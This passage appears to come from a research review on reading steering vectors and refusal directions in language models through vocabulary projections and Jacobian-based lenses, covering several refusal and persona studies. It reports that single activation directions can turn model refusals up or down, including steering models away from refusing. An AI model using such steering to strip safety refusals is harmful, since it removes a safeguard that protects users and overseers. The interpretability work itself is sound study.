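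A low $\rho$ doesn't show that a vector merely tilts the output towards certain words, as Gupta takes it to, because later layers may also have used the part that the projection removed. In the example, they could have computed something else from the first coordinate. A companion experiment would separate these explanations by adding all of $v$ at the chosen layer, then subtracting the token part, $A^{+}A\,v$, just before the final normalisation. The later layers then receive the complete vector, and only its direct effect on the listed tokens is missing. If steering fails here too, it depended on that direct effect. If it works here but fails with $v_\perp$, the later layers needed the token part.

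## What do refusal directions show when projected onto tokens?

In the most detailed study so far, the refusal direction's token list matched the model's usual refusal opening almost perfectly, but most of the steered answers that began with this opening went on to answer the question. A list containing "sorry" or "cannot" can therefore be harder to interpret than it seems, even though refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases. Other work suggests that several directions can make a model refuse, and that refusal words often enter the residual stream in later layers than those where researchers add these directions.

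Interest in refusal directions dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each chat model they studied, one direction was enough to turn refusal up or down. Comparing harmful with harmless instructions gives a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions, so they had to choose one, and how researchers choose affects what the token list can show.

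### Choosing a direction by its refusal words

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, describe the usual method. A researcher lists the words with which a model tends to begin a refusal, such as "I" or "As", and scores each candidate by how much it changes their probability at the start of an answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, define the score as

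$$\log \sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

where $R$ is the set of refusal words and $p_t$ the probability that the answer begins with token $t$. This is the log-odds that the first token is a refusal word.

If someone projects the selected direction onto the vocabulary and finds "I" near the top, the selection partly explains that result. Selection can favour candidates with refusal words near the top but can't put the words there, because all the candidates (160 in a 32-layer model with five token positions) are computed from activations, not from the list of refusal words. The score also includes the responses of all later layers, which the projection leaves out, so a candidate from the middle of the model can score highly without any refusal words among its top tokens. Near the last layer, the score and the projection measure almost the same thing, so refusal words are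 less surprising there.

Judging refusal by a response's first words also leads to mistakes. Siu and colleagues give the examples "I can do that!", which complies but begins with a refusal word, and "Here's why I cannot help", which refuses but doesn't begin with one. Their method, COSMIC, ignores the output. It picks the direction that makes the model's internal states on harmless prompts most similar to its usual states on harmful ones, and that has the opposite effect when reversed. They report that it steers about as well as earlier methods, so a working direction can be found without refusal words. A token list from such a direction would be better evidence, because refusal words played no part in choosing the direction.

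COSMIC's own weakness is that it compares states by raw cosine similarity. Subtracting a mean from the states changes their cosines, although Siu and colleagues argue that cosines don't depend on an origin. They also suggest that a good refusal direction may be very hard to extract from Gemma-2-27B, because its states on harmful and harmless prompts had an abnormally high cosine similarity. A large shared offset would produce the same similarity even if the two groups were easy to separate.

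### "As" does not make a refusal

Kazei found a refusal direction without using a word list. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, of which it refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. At the last layer, a linear classifier separating refusals from wrong answers was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best classifier that saw only the question.

The top ten tokens for the classifier's direction were all forms of "as", including the Chinese equivalents 作为一个 and 作为 in second and third place. The eleventh was "there", which begins the next most common kind of refusal. Qwen3-1.7B is a tied model, so readings from early layers can return the input tokens, but this reading comes from the last layer, where that is no longer a concern. The state at the last layer directly determines the first word of the response, which makes the result less surprising. Nearly all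 the refusals began with "As", while wrong answers can begin with almost anything, so the classifier could do well just by detecting that the first word would be "As".

Spelling variants have similar unembedding rows, so ten forms of one word are also not ten independent findings. Better evidence comes from a second classifier, which Kazei fitted using only questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.33 with the first classifier's, but it gave the same vocabulary, with higher scores.

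Kazei used this second direction in the steering test on 30 wrong answers. The table adds the share of full refusals to the rates of refusal openings, and compares steering with simply forcing the first word:

| Intervention | Typical refusal opening | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Push of 0.3 times the state's length | 50% | 13% |
| Push of 0.9 times | 97% | 30% |
| Push of 1.8 times | 100% | 30% |
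| First word forced to be "As" | 100% | 37% |
| First word forced to be "No" | | 27% |

When the steering vector was 0.9 times the state's length, 29 of the 30 answers began like a refusal, but only 9 were refusals. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the steered model began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. The unsteered model named Luis Llosa. Both answers were wrong, as the director was Jacques Audiard.

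Forcing the word "As" without changing the activations produced 11 refusals, two more than the push did. Steering therefore seems to have done little more than choose the first word, after which the model continued as it would after any such opening. Kazei describes the results as consistent with complete mediation at the first token. Thirty questions are too few to establish that the rates are equal, because a true rate from about 15 to 49 per cent could plausibly give 9 refusals. The direction did matter, since control directions produced at most 40 per cent refusal openings and 13 per cent full refusals at pushes of up to 0.9 times the state's length.

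A response can also be a refusal without a typical opening. Kazei pushed the model away from refusing on 30 questions that it normally refused. With a push 0.3 times the state's length, 23 per cent of the answers still had a typical refusal opening, but 40 per cent were still refusals. Most of the non-refusals were wrong, so the refusals had generally not been suppressing correct answers. Even without steering, all 12 of the wrong answers tested in Llama 3.2 3B began like refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", before going on to answer.

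Some of the refusals in Qwen are debatable. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B itself, counted "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as a refusal, although it is a false statement. A stricter grader with web search reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. The direction may therefore partly represent a way of talking about recent events rather than a decision to decline.

### An apology that never appears

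Kazei also analysed the refusal states with a sparse autoencoder. One of its features, which projects to the same forms of "as" as the classifier, was active before every refusal and before 49 per cent of wrong answers. Adding this opener feature's direction at about 0.46 times the state's length gave all 30 wrong answers a refusal opening, and again 30 per cent of them became full refusals.

Another feature projects to words like "Sorry" and "Oops", so a reader would label it "apology". It was active before 97 per cent of refusals, but the model didn't apologise in them. With the feature's direction added at two strengths, none of 60 answers began with "Sorry" or "Oops". At the higher strength, 13 of 30 answers began with "There", a word the direction promotes more weakly.

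The projection can still be right, because "Sorry" probably started so far behind that even a large rise in its logit didn't make it the most likely token. "There" got a smaller boost but was already a plausible way to begin. The projection's top token is certain to become the most likely one only when the push is very strong, and these pushes were about 0.5 and 0.9 times the state's length.

A feature for official language, with tokens such as "hereby" and "respectfully", behaved the same way. Kazei interprets both features as markers of tone that accompany refusals but do not determine their wording. This is plausible, but the autoencoder was trained on the base model and captured only about half of the variance in these states, so its features may not correspond to the model's own units.

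### Directions from data and from the output

Kazei compared six candidate refusal directions, which fell into two families. The data family contains the classifier directions and the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers. The output family contains the opener feature and a direction that Kazei trained to make refusal openings as probable as possible. Cosine similarities were 0.33 to 0.59 within the data family, 0.64 within the output family and 0.09 to 0.27 between families. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

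Even within the data family, the first classifier's direction and the difference in means were 63 degrees apart. The difference in means connects the centres of the two groups. A classifier gives less weight to directions in which the groups vary a lot, and Kazei's approximates

$$w \approx \Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states. Suppose that the means differ by (3, 1), and that the standard deviations are 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Dividing by the variances gives about (0.19, 1), which is 61 degrees away from (3, 1). If the token "current" has the row (1, 0) and "as" has the row (0, 1), the difference in means ranks "current" first, and the classifier's direction ranks "as" first.

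Something similar happened in the real lists. For the difference in means, "as" still came first, but it was the only token in the top ten shared with the classifier's list. The list also contained "current", "currently", "present" and the Chinese for "I don't have". With only the questions about events after the cutoff, the words about the present dominated. A plain average of the refusal states gave only common sentence openers such as "The" and "In". So the same refusals can seem to be about phrasing or about being up to date, depending on how the researcher computes the direction.

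The output family needed much smaller pushes to change the first word. Kazei measured this on 201 wrong answers that had played no part in training the optimised direction:

| Push, relative to the state's length | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier direction | 22% | 29% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
| Opener feature | 40% | 64% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised direction | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

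This supports the distinction between a direction that measures something and a vector added to the model's states. A classifier can detect a difference even if that difference doesn't affect the output. Kazei found a further sign of this by fitting another classifier to the states before the final normalisation, where the pushes were applied. It was about as accurate as the original (88.9 against 89.4 per cent), but the largest push along its direction produced refusal openings only 41 per cent of the time.

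However, the output family's advantage has a narrow meaning because the test measured openings, which the optimised direction was trained to produce. That training also guaranteed its list of "As" variants. On full refusals, all three directions levelled off at about 30 per cent, but the output family reached that level at 0.3 times the state's length, where the classifier direction had reached 13 per cent.

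### Do the findings carry over to safety refusals?

The models in this study refused because they lacked knowledge, not because the request might cause harm, and Kazei didn't test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction. The models are small, and the one-in-three result comes from pushes after the last layer of a single model. In Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei added the direction after layer 19 of 26, a push of 0.9 times the state's length turned 40 per cent of wrong answers into refusals. A push of about six times the state's length raised this to 87 per cent, although such extreme pushes can disrupt the model in other ways. The token list for this direction included "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas".

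Safety refusals also have less distinctive openings, because they often begin with "I", as many ordinary answers do. A token list headed by "I" would therefore be weaker evidence of refusal than one headed by "As" is in Qwen.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, so there is no single safety direction to project. These directions form a cone, meaning that any mixture of them with positive weights is also in the cone. Mixing two directions also mixes their token scores, so the cone contains a continuous range of token lists. Since all its directions steer towards refusal, successful steering can't identify the right list, which is another case of the non-identifiability problem.

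*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared eleven refusal directions, covering harmful, impossible, incomplete and other requests. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost orthogonal. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals of impossible or unclear requests formed another. Ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts. A common baseline can give unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.5, so the moderate similarity may not reflect a shared refusal component.

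The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common. At the strengths in the paper's main comparison, ten of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 96 per cent of harmful prompts, and the other made it refuse 92 per cent. Gemma also refused nearly all the harmless prompts, so moderate differences between the directions would not show up in these tests. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception, with refusal rates of 50 per cent for harmful prompts and 47 per cent for harmless ones, compared with 50 per cent for both without steering.

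The directions differed most in the wording of the responses they produced. Directions from requests that treated the model as a person produced statements stressing that it wasn't human, those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and safety directions produced mentions of illegality or harm. If token lists reflect this wording, projecting the eleven directions should give eleven recognisably different lists, even though the directions have similar effects on how often the model refuses.

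### Harmfulness and refusal words

A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts has a further problem, because the two sets differ in two ways. The model may represent one set as harmful, and it is also about to refuse that set:

$$r \approx f_{\text{harm}} + f_{\text{refuse}}$$

If a refusal direction combines a part that represents harm with a part that promotes refusal wording, projecting the first could give words about danger or crime, and projecting the second could give "I" or "sorry". Either list would accurately describe part of the vector. Choosing candidate directions by the probability of refusal words favours those in which the second part has more influence.

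Several studies suggest that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently. The multilingual study by Wang and colleagues cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found this, and its own results are consistent with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless prompts formed more distinct clusters in Yoruba than in German, with silhouette scores (a measure of cluster separation) of 0.32 and 0.22. Yet the model complied with 83 per cent of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because silhouette scores also depend on how compact each cluster is.

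Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, located the two parts in different components of the model. They compared the base and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. To measure support for refusal in a state $h$, they used a logit lens with two fixed sets of eight words:

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(h)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(h)}$$

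Here $z_t(h)$ is the lens's logit for token $t$. The refusal set $R$ includes "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance set $C$ includes "Sure", "Here" and "First". The change in $E$ across an attention or feedforward update measures how much that update promotes refusal words. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so an update that promotes refusal words equally on both scores zero.

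Classifiers could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and training for chat didn't systematically improve their accuracy. But feedforward networks promoted refusal words more strongly in the chat model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 per cent of the positive feedforward contributions in base models and 64 per cent in chat models. How late in the network this promotion happens depends partly on the prompt format. When six pairs received identical prompts in a plain format, total promotion again grew in every pair, but the last quarter's share grew in only two.

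To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues swapped attention updates between harmful and harmless prompts, which shifted $E$ at the output. They then restored the original feedforward updates in a few later layers. This removed 26.5 per cent of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 82.8 per cent in Gemma 4 12B. Restoring attention updates in the same layers removed at most 19 per cent and sometimes increased the shift. The swap also changed full answers in Gemma 4 12B, where copying attention updates from harmful prompts raised the number of refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 harmless prompts. Restoring the feedforward updates brought it back to 16. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the swap had no effect on the number of refusals.

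These results help explain how a refusal direction from the middle of a model could work even with no refusal words in its token list. The direction may mark a request as harmful, a signal that the feedforward networks in later layers then convert into refusal words. Projection skips those networks, so the words would not appear in the list.

The result of a vocabulary reading also depends on where in the output it is taken. In six models with reasoning switched on, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but feedforward networks strongly promoted refusal words only immediately before the visible answer. A reading taken in the middle of the reasoning could therefore miss a refusal that the model goes on to give.

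### One direction, many opening words

Refusal words differ between languages, so translation is a useful test. Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from translations of the same prompts in 14 languages. In Gemma-2-9B, refusals typically begin with "I" in English, "Ich" in German and 我 in Chinese, while Japanese ones can begin with part of an apology, 申し訳. But the directions were roughly parallel across languages near the layers where the researchers extracted them. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most of the languages, though in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58 to 28 per cent.

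A list of words could account for some of this, though it looks like evidence that the direction represents refusal in general rather than particular words. Suppose a direction raises the logits of "I" and "Ich" by 5 each, and "Ich" is already 10 ahead of "I" in a German conversation. "Ich" will stay ahead, so the same set of boosts can produce the right word in each language. Kazei's list is also multilingual, with English and Chinese forms of "as".

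Alternatively, the direction may represent something independent of language, such as harmfulness, while later layers determine the words. The top tokens should include refusal words from many languages if the first explanation is right, but needn't include any if the second is. Projecting each language's direction at several depths would help to separate the two. If directions from other languages projected much more strongly onto English words, neither explanation would fit well.

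### Are refusal words more than chance?

When two or three refusal words appear in a list, a reader needs to know how high such words would rank anyway. Weng and colleagues addressed a version of this question with a control for their own measure. They built 16 control vocabularies, each the same size as their sets of refusal and compliance words. Eight consisted of random tokens. In the other eight, each random token had an unembedding row of roughly the same length as that of the word it replaced, which matters because long rows produce large logits whatever they represent.

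They then divided the total of the positive contributions for the real words by the median total for the 16 controls. A ratio of 1 means that the updates promote refusal words no more than arbitrary ones:

| Component | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

Both ratios increased in all 18 pairs, and in every chat model the ratio was higher for feedforward networks than for attention. So larger updates in chat models don't fully explain the late promotion of refusal words.

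Only half of the control vocabularies match row length, and the median combines matched and unmatched ones. None of them matches how often the words occur or begin an answer. "I", "Sure" and "Here" are common first words, while most random tokens would not be. A stricter test would use other common first words, such as "The" and "There", to check whether the effect is specific to refusal or applies to common first words in general.

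Weng and colleagues also repeated their analysis in three models with other refusal vocabularies, including words chosen automatically because they distinguished refusals from other answers. Feedforward networks promoted refusal words more than attention did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The automatically chosen words didn't always look like refusal words. For Qwen3-14B, the top three were "I", "or" and "'m", and for Qwen3-8B they included "instructions". A reader would probably dismiss "or" as noise in a token list, although it is statistically a good sign of refusal in Qwen3-14B.

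This control concerns what the layers add to the stream, not what a steering vector promotes, but the same idea would work for a vector $r$. One would average the projection scores of the refusal words,

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(r)$$

and compare the result with the averages for many random sets whose rows have matching lengths. The word set should come from a different source than the one used to select the direction, or the comparison will again reward the selection. Random directions would be a useful second control.

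## Do lenses that account for later layers give better readings?

Two newer methods are designed to account for the later layers that vocabulary projection leaves out. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is trained on examples to predict the model's final output from a layer's states. The Jacobian lens (July 2026) measures what later layers do, on average, to a small change in the state. The Jacobian lens is the more natural tool for steering vectors, because a steering vector is itself a change to the state.

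### A map that matches the final prediction

For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens has a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In a tied model, this includes removing the echo of the input token.

The map can match the model's output closely even when later layers use different information. Suppose the final logit of "red" is $x_1 + z$, where $x_1$ is a coordinate of the current state and $z$ is a value that attention later fetches from an earlier position. Suppose also that a second coordinate, $x_2$, always equals $z$, but no later layer reads it. The map's only input is the current state, so its best fit is $x_1 + x_2$, which predicts the logit perfectly. Adding the vector (0, 1) to the state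 would raise the lens's score for "red" by 1 but leave the real logit unchanged.

The offset causes a separate problem. Steering changes the mapped state by

$$\big[A_\ell(h + \alpha v) + b_\ell\big] - \big[A_\ell h + b_\ell\big] = \alpha A_\ell v$$

so $b_\ell$ cancels and has no place in the reading of a vector. It turns out to do much of the work. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, fitted a tuned lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers the matrix did almost nothing, and without the offset the lens's predictions nearly matched those of the logit lens. For a steering vector from those layers, a correctly applied tuned lens should therefore return more or less the logit lens's list.

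The tuned lens also tends to skip to the answer. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens's top token was "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58 per cent of the way through, and only later "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens's training rewards skipping ahead. This tendency also limited what Nadaf's tuned-lens check could find.

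### From a small push to a token list

Add a small vector $\varepsilon v$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final state at that position or a later one, $t'$, changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\varepsilon v$$

The fraction is a Jacobian like the one in the null-space argument, but for the final state instead of the logits. It differs for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

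$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then put this matrix in front of the usual readout:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

When $t' = t$, the Jacobian is $I + M$, where $I$ is the direct path and $M$ is the later layers' responses. Replacing the whole average with $I$ gives the logit lens. At later positions, the Jacobian has no identity term, because only attention can carry the vector from one position to another.

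The earlier example of removing a token from a vector shows what the correction adds. The token "no" had the row (1, 0), the vector was $v = (0, 1)$, and a later layer copied the second coordinate into the first. The logit lens gives "no" a score of 0. With the copying included,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jv = (1, 1)$$

and the score is 1, which matches the change in the logit if we ignore the final normalisation's rescaling.

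The lens also supplies one vector per token at each layer. Apart from a common scale factor, token $t$'s score for a direction $v$ is

$$u_t^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,J_\ell\,v = d_{\ell,t} \cdot v, \qquad d_{\ell,t} = J_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,u_t$$

where $g$ is the final normalisation's gain. Taking the dot product with $d_{\ell,t}$ reads token $t$ from a state or a steering vector, and adding $d_{\ell,t}$ to the state writes it. Gong and colleagues include the gain in this definition, but Gurnee and colleagues define their lens vectors without it, so published versions can differ in the same way as ordinary token lists.

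By default, the Sonnet 4.5 lens stops at the penultimate layer, because including the last block sometimes made the lists noisier. Leaving that block out may do more harm than good when reading some steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues trained a penultimate-layer vector in Qwen, and much of its benefit depended on the last block.

### Where it reads well

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, tuned and logit lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a specific word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that word near the top of its list at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for translation, order of operations, rhyme planning and typing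 errors. A Jacobian lens built from ten prompts was enough to outperform both alternatives.

The ranking reversed when the lenses were scored on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens for most of the network. So a lens that predicts the output well can still give a poor reading of what a state contains.

An outside reviewer, invited by Anthropic to assess the paper publicly, noted an appendix result in which the lens beat the logit lens only mildly when the average covered only the effect on the current position. Most of the measured gain came from effects on later tokens. But the tests may understate the correction's value in the middle layers, because they count a word that appears at any layer, and with the logit lens it often appears in a late one. Later positions also matter for steering, since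 a vector may change a word several tokens after the position where it was added.

In Sonnet 4.5, the new lens's readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, they often named intermediate concepts, and after that they named the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to find it. Nadaf's function vectors with unreadable token lists worked best in very early layers. If readings vary with depth in a similar way in Nadaf's models, the new lens would be noisiest where the old one failed.

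### Writing with the lens's vectors

To test whether the model uses the directions that the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one token's vector for another's. They first find the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the two lens vectors, $d_s$ and $d_t$, that best fit the state, and then exchange them:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(d_t - d_s)$$

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, though the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 such prompts, random swaps within a category produced the answer that fit the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

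Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6", because if it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The outside reviewer found this argument persuasive, although in a replication on Qwen3.6-27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

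Swapping countries gave the right capital, language or continent in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words failed in all 48. The swaps worked best when the original concept's lens vector was already strongly present in the state.

Another experiment used something very close to an ordinary steering vector. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues took the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result by a positive combination of 16 lens vectors. This readable part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's squared length. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, swapped the sport it had chosen for another, and asked for its name:

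| Direction used for the swap | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

A token list can therefore describe a small part of a vector and still capture the part that determines what the model names. However, the comparison favours the readable part, because the experiment scaled all the changes to the same length, although the readable part is only about a quarter as long as the whole original vector ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$).

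Naming a word is also the kind of behaviour the lens is built to predict, and other behaviour can bypass the part the lens can read. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect and the model continued in fluent Spanish.

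Verb tense gave a similar result. A difference-in-means direction for past tense, with its readable part removed, still responded to past-tense sentences by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A model can use grammar without preparing to name it, which may be why Nadaf's past-tense vector steered well despite its meaningless token list. It is still unclear whether refusing works more like naming an author or continuing in Spanish.

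### What the correction leaves in place

The Jacobian changes the direction that reaches the unembedding matrix but leaves the matrix itself unchanged, so long rows still produce large scores. Under-trained tokens still have similar rows, so they can still appear together in a list of top-scoring tokens.

Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding row still leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it also adds $J_\ell^\top\mathrm{diag}(g)\,c$ to every lens vector. This doesn't affect token rankings or the direction $d_t - d_s$ of a swap, though it can change the amounts that the swap exchanges. Steering with a single token's lens vector includes this arbitrary term. It also assumes the Euclidean inner product, as adding a plain unembedding row does.

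Averaging removes differences between contexts. If the later layers make $v$ promote "yes" in half of all contexts and suppress it equally in the other half, its average effect on "yes" is zero and the list won't contain "yes". Sinii and colleagues found this kind of variation in the effects of their layer-0 vector.

Averaging may be a particular problem for refusal. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over pretraining-like text, in which a model rarely has a harmful request to decline. Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness is converted into refusal words, but if this happens mainly in conversations, an average over web text will contain little of it. Changing the text barely affected the lens's performance on the six prompt sets, but those sets didn't test refusal. A lens built from harmful chat prompts would be a better check on a refusal direction.

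The Jacobian also describes only how the network responds to small changes in the state. Experimenters often steer with vectors whose length is a large fraction of the state's, and the network can respond differently to changes that large.

### Cleaner and longer readings

The R-lens changes how the Jacobian is calculated without changing the model's forward pass. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, the backward pass treats the normalisation's scale and part of the activation function as constants. It also halves the gradient where a feedforward network multiplies two quantities. This reportedly gives cleaner readings in early layers.

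Halving the gradient can make it underestimate the effect of adding a steering vector. For example, if $f(x) = x \cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the ordinary derivative is 6, and increasing $x$ by 0.1 raises $f$ by about 0.6. The halved gradient is 3, which attributes the existing output correctly ($3 \times 3 = 9$) but predicts an increase of only 0.3. So the R-lens may be better at showing what a state contains and worse at estimating what an added vector does.

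Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a further version, the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's gradients and filters out spurious tokens. The J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The filtering makes the token lists easier to read, but it may hide evidence that a direction contains something odd.

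All these lenses rank single tokens, so "photosynthesis" may appear only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues propose two remedies. Their template lens starts from passages that stop just before a chosen word $w$ and computes

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation for that word, $\mu$ the average for the others, $\Sigma$ the covariance, and $\lambda$ a small constant. On a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But the method finds what predicts a word, not what causes it, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing, and the researchers simply removed them. The other remedy, the oracle lens, trains a model to propose whole phrases. It needs two extra trained models and explained 31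 per cent of the whitened variance in Haiku 4.5's activations.

Gong and colleagues instead have the model complete phrases from the first tokens that a lens finds. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the intended phrase reached the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens. The main difficulty was proposing the right phrase, since it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases when the researchers added it to the candidates. The model also uses the original prompt to propose phrases. A steering vector has no original prompt, so the method would need another source of candidates to read one.

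### Reading directions instead of activations

Most of these tests concern activations. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tried the Jacobian lens on contrastive directions. They wrote pairs of prompts that created a form of uncertainty without naming it, and projected the difference between the model's states:

| Source of uncertainty | Tokens that the direction promotes |
|---|---|
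| Ambiguity | ambiguous, ambiguity |
| Conflicting evidence | controversial, contentious |
| Missing information | cannot, unable |
| General uncertainty | dubious, suspicious, questionable |

These lists are clear, and the words weren't in the prompts' descriptions of the situation. But someone who saw "cannot" and "unable" without knowing the source might well label the third direction "refusal", so the words can have two explanations even if the lens reads them correctly.

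The same paper also built directions from tokens by averaging the lens vectors of words for doubt, subtracting the average for words of certainty, and making the resulting directions orthogonal. Steering with them could make models hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. Subtracting one average from the other removes any part that all lens vectors share, including the arbitrary shift. This result is more promising than Todd and colleagues' attempt to rebuild function vectors from their top tokens, though expressing doubt is much more a matter of word choice than most of those tasks were.

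The largest test so far gave messier lists. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an assistant direction in each of 31 languages from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, halfway through the model. They subtracted the mean activation during role-play (as a shaman, angel or prisoner, for example) from the mean during the model's default answers to the same 50 questions. They then read the directions in several ways:

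| Method | Assistant end | Role-play end |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, first vector in a sparse combination | "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11 | |
| Jacobian lens, ranking | areas, activities, related, assistance | "eternal" and "forever" in Chinese; "Erotische" and "Geile" in German |
| Sparse autoencoder | explanations of what things are for; assessment; medical content | years and dates; poetic language; heartbreak |
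| Logit lens, English direction | "contributes to", "-pill", "comprehensively advance" | "named", "this industry", "most suitable" |

Yoo and colleagues found no interpretable content in the logit lens's lists for any language. That judgement is partly subjective, because the listed phrases "contributes to" and "comprehensively advance" would fit a theme of policies and recommendations. Still, the Jacobian lens repeated the same few words across languages, and it outperformed the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5 at a depth comparable to layer 32.

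### What the assistant lists establish

The recurring words are good evidence that the assistant directions, on average, promote the vocabulary of practical advice, but weaker evidence that they represent an assistant persona. The activations were averaged over whole responses, and the questions included "What advice would you give for maintaining friendships?" A default answer to that question is likely to contain recommendations, while a shaman's answer may well mention eternity. The lists could therefore reflect the style of the two sets of text without identifying what makes the model an assistant. Reading a direction extracted from different questions, such as programming problems, would help to separate style from persona.

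The agreement between languages is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the prompts were translations of one English set, and the directions for the 29 languages other than English and Chinese had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.785, so they should give similar lists.

Yoo and colleagues describe the role-play end as dominated by Chinese literary terms. The Chinese for "eternal" ranked first in 15 languages, but "Erotische" ranked first in 15 others. The paper's sample lists for Thai and Tamil omit that top token. For the Chinese direction, sexual words appeared at the assistant end, ahead of "adherence". The paper takes "adherence" as a possible sign of a persona based on following rules. Nothing in the questions or roles obviously explains these results. The sexual words may be under-trained tokens. Projecting random directions through the same lens would show whether these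 words appear regardless of direction.

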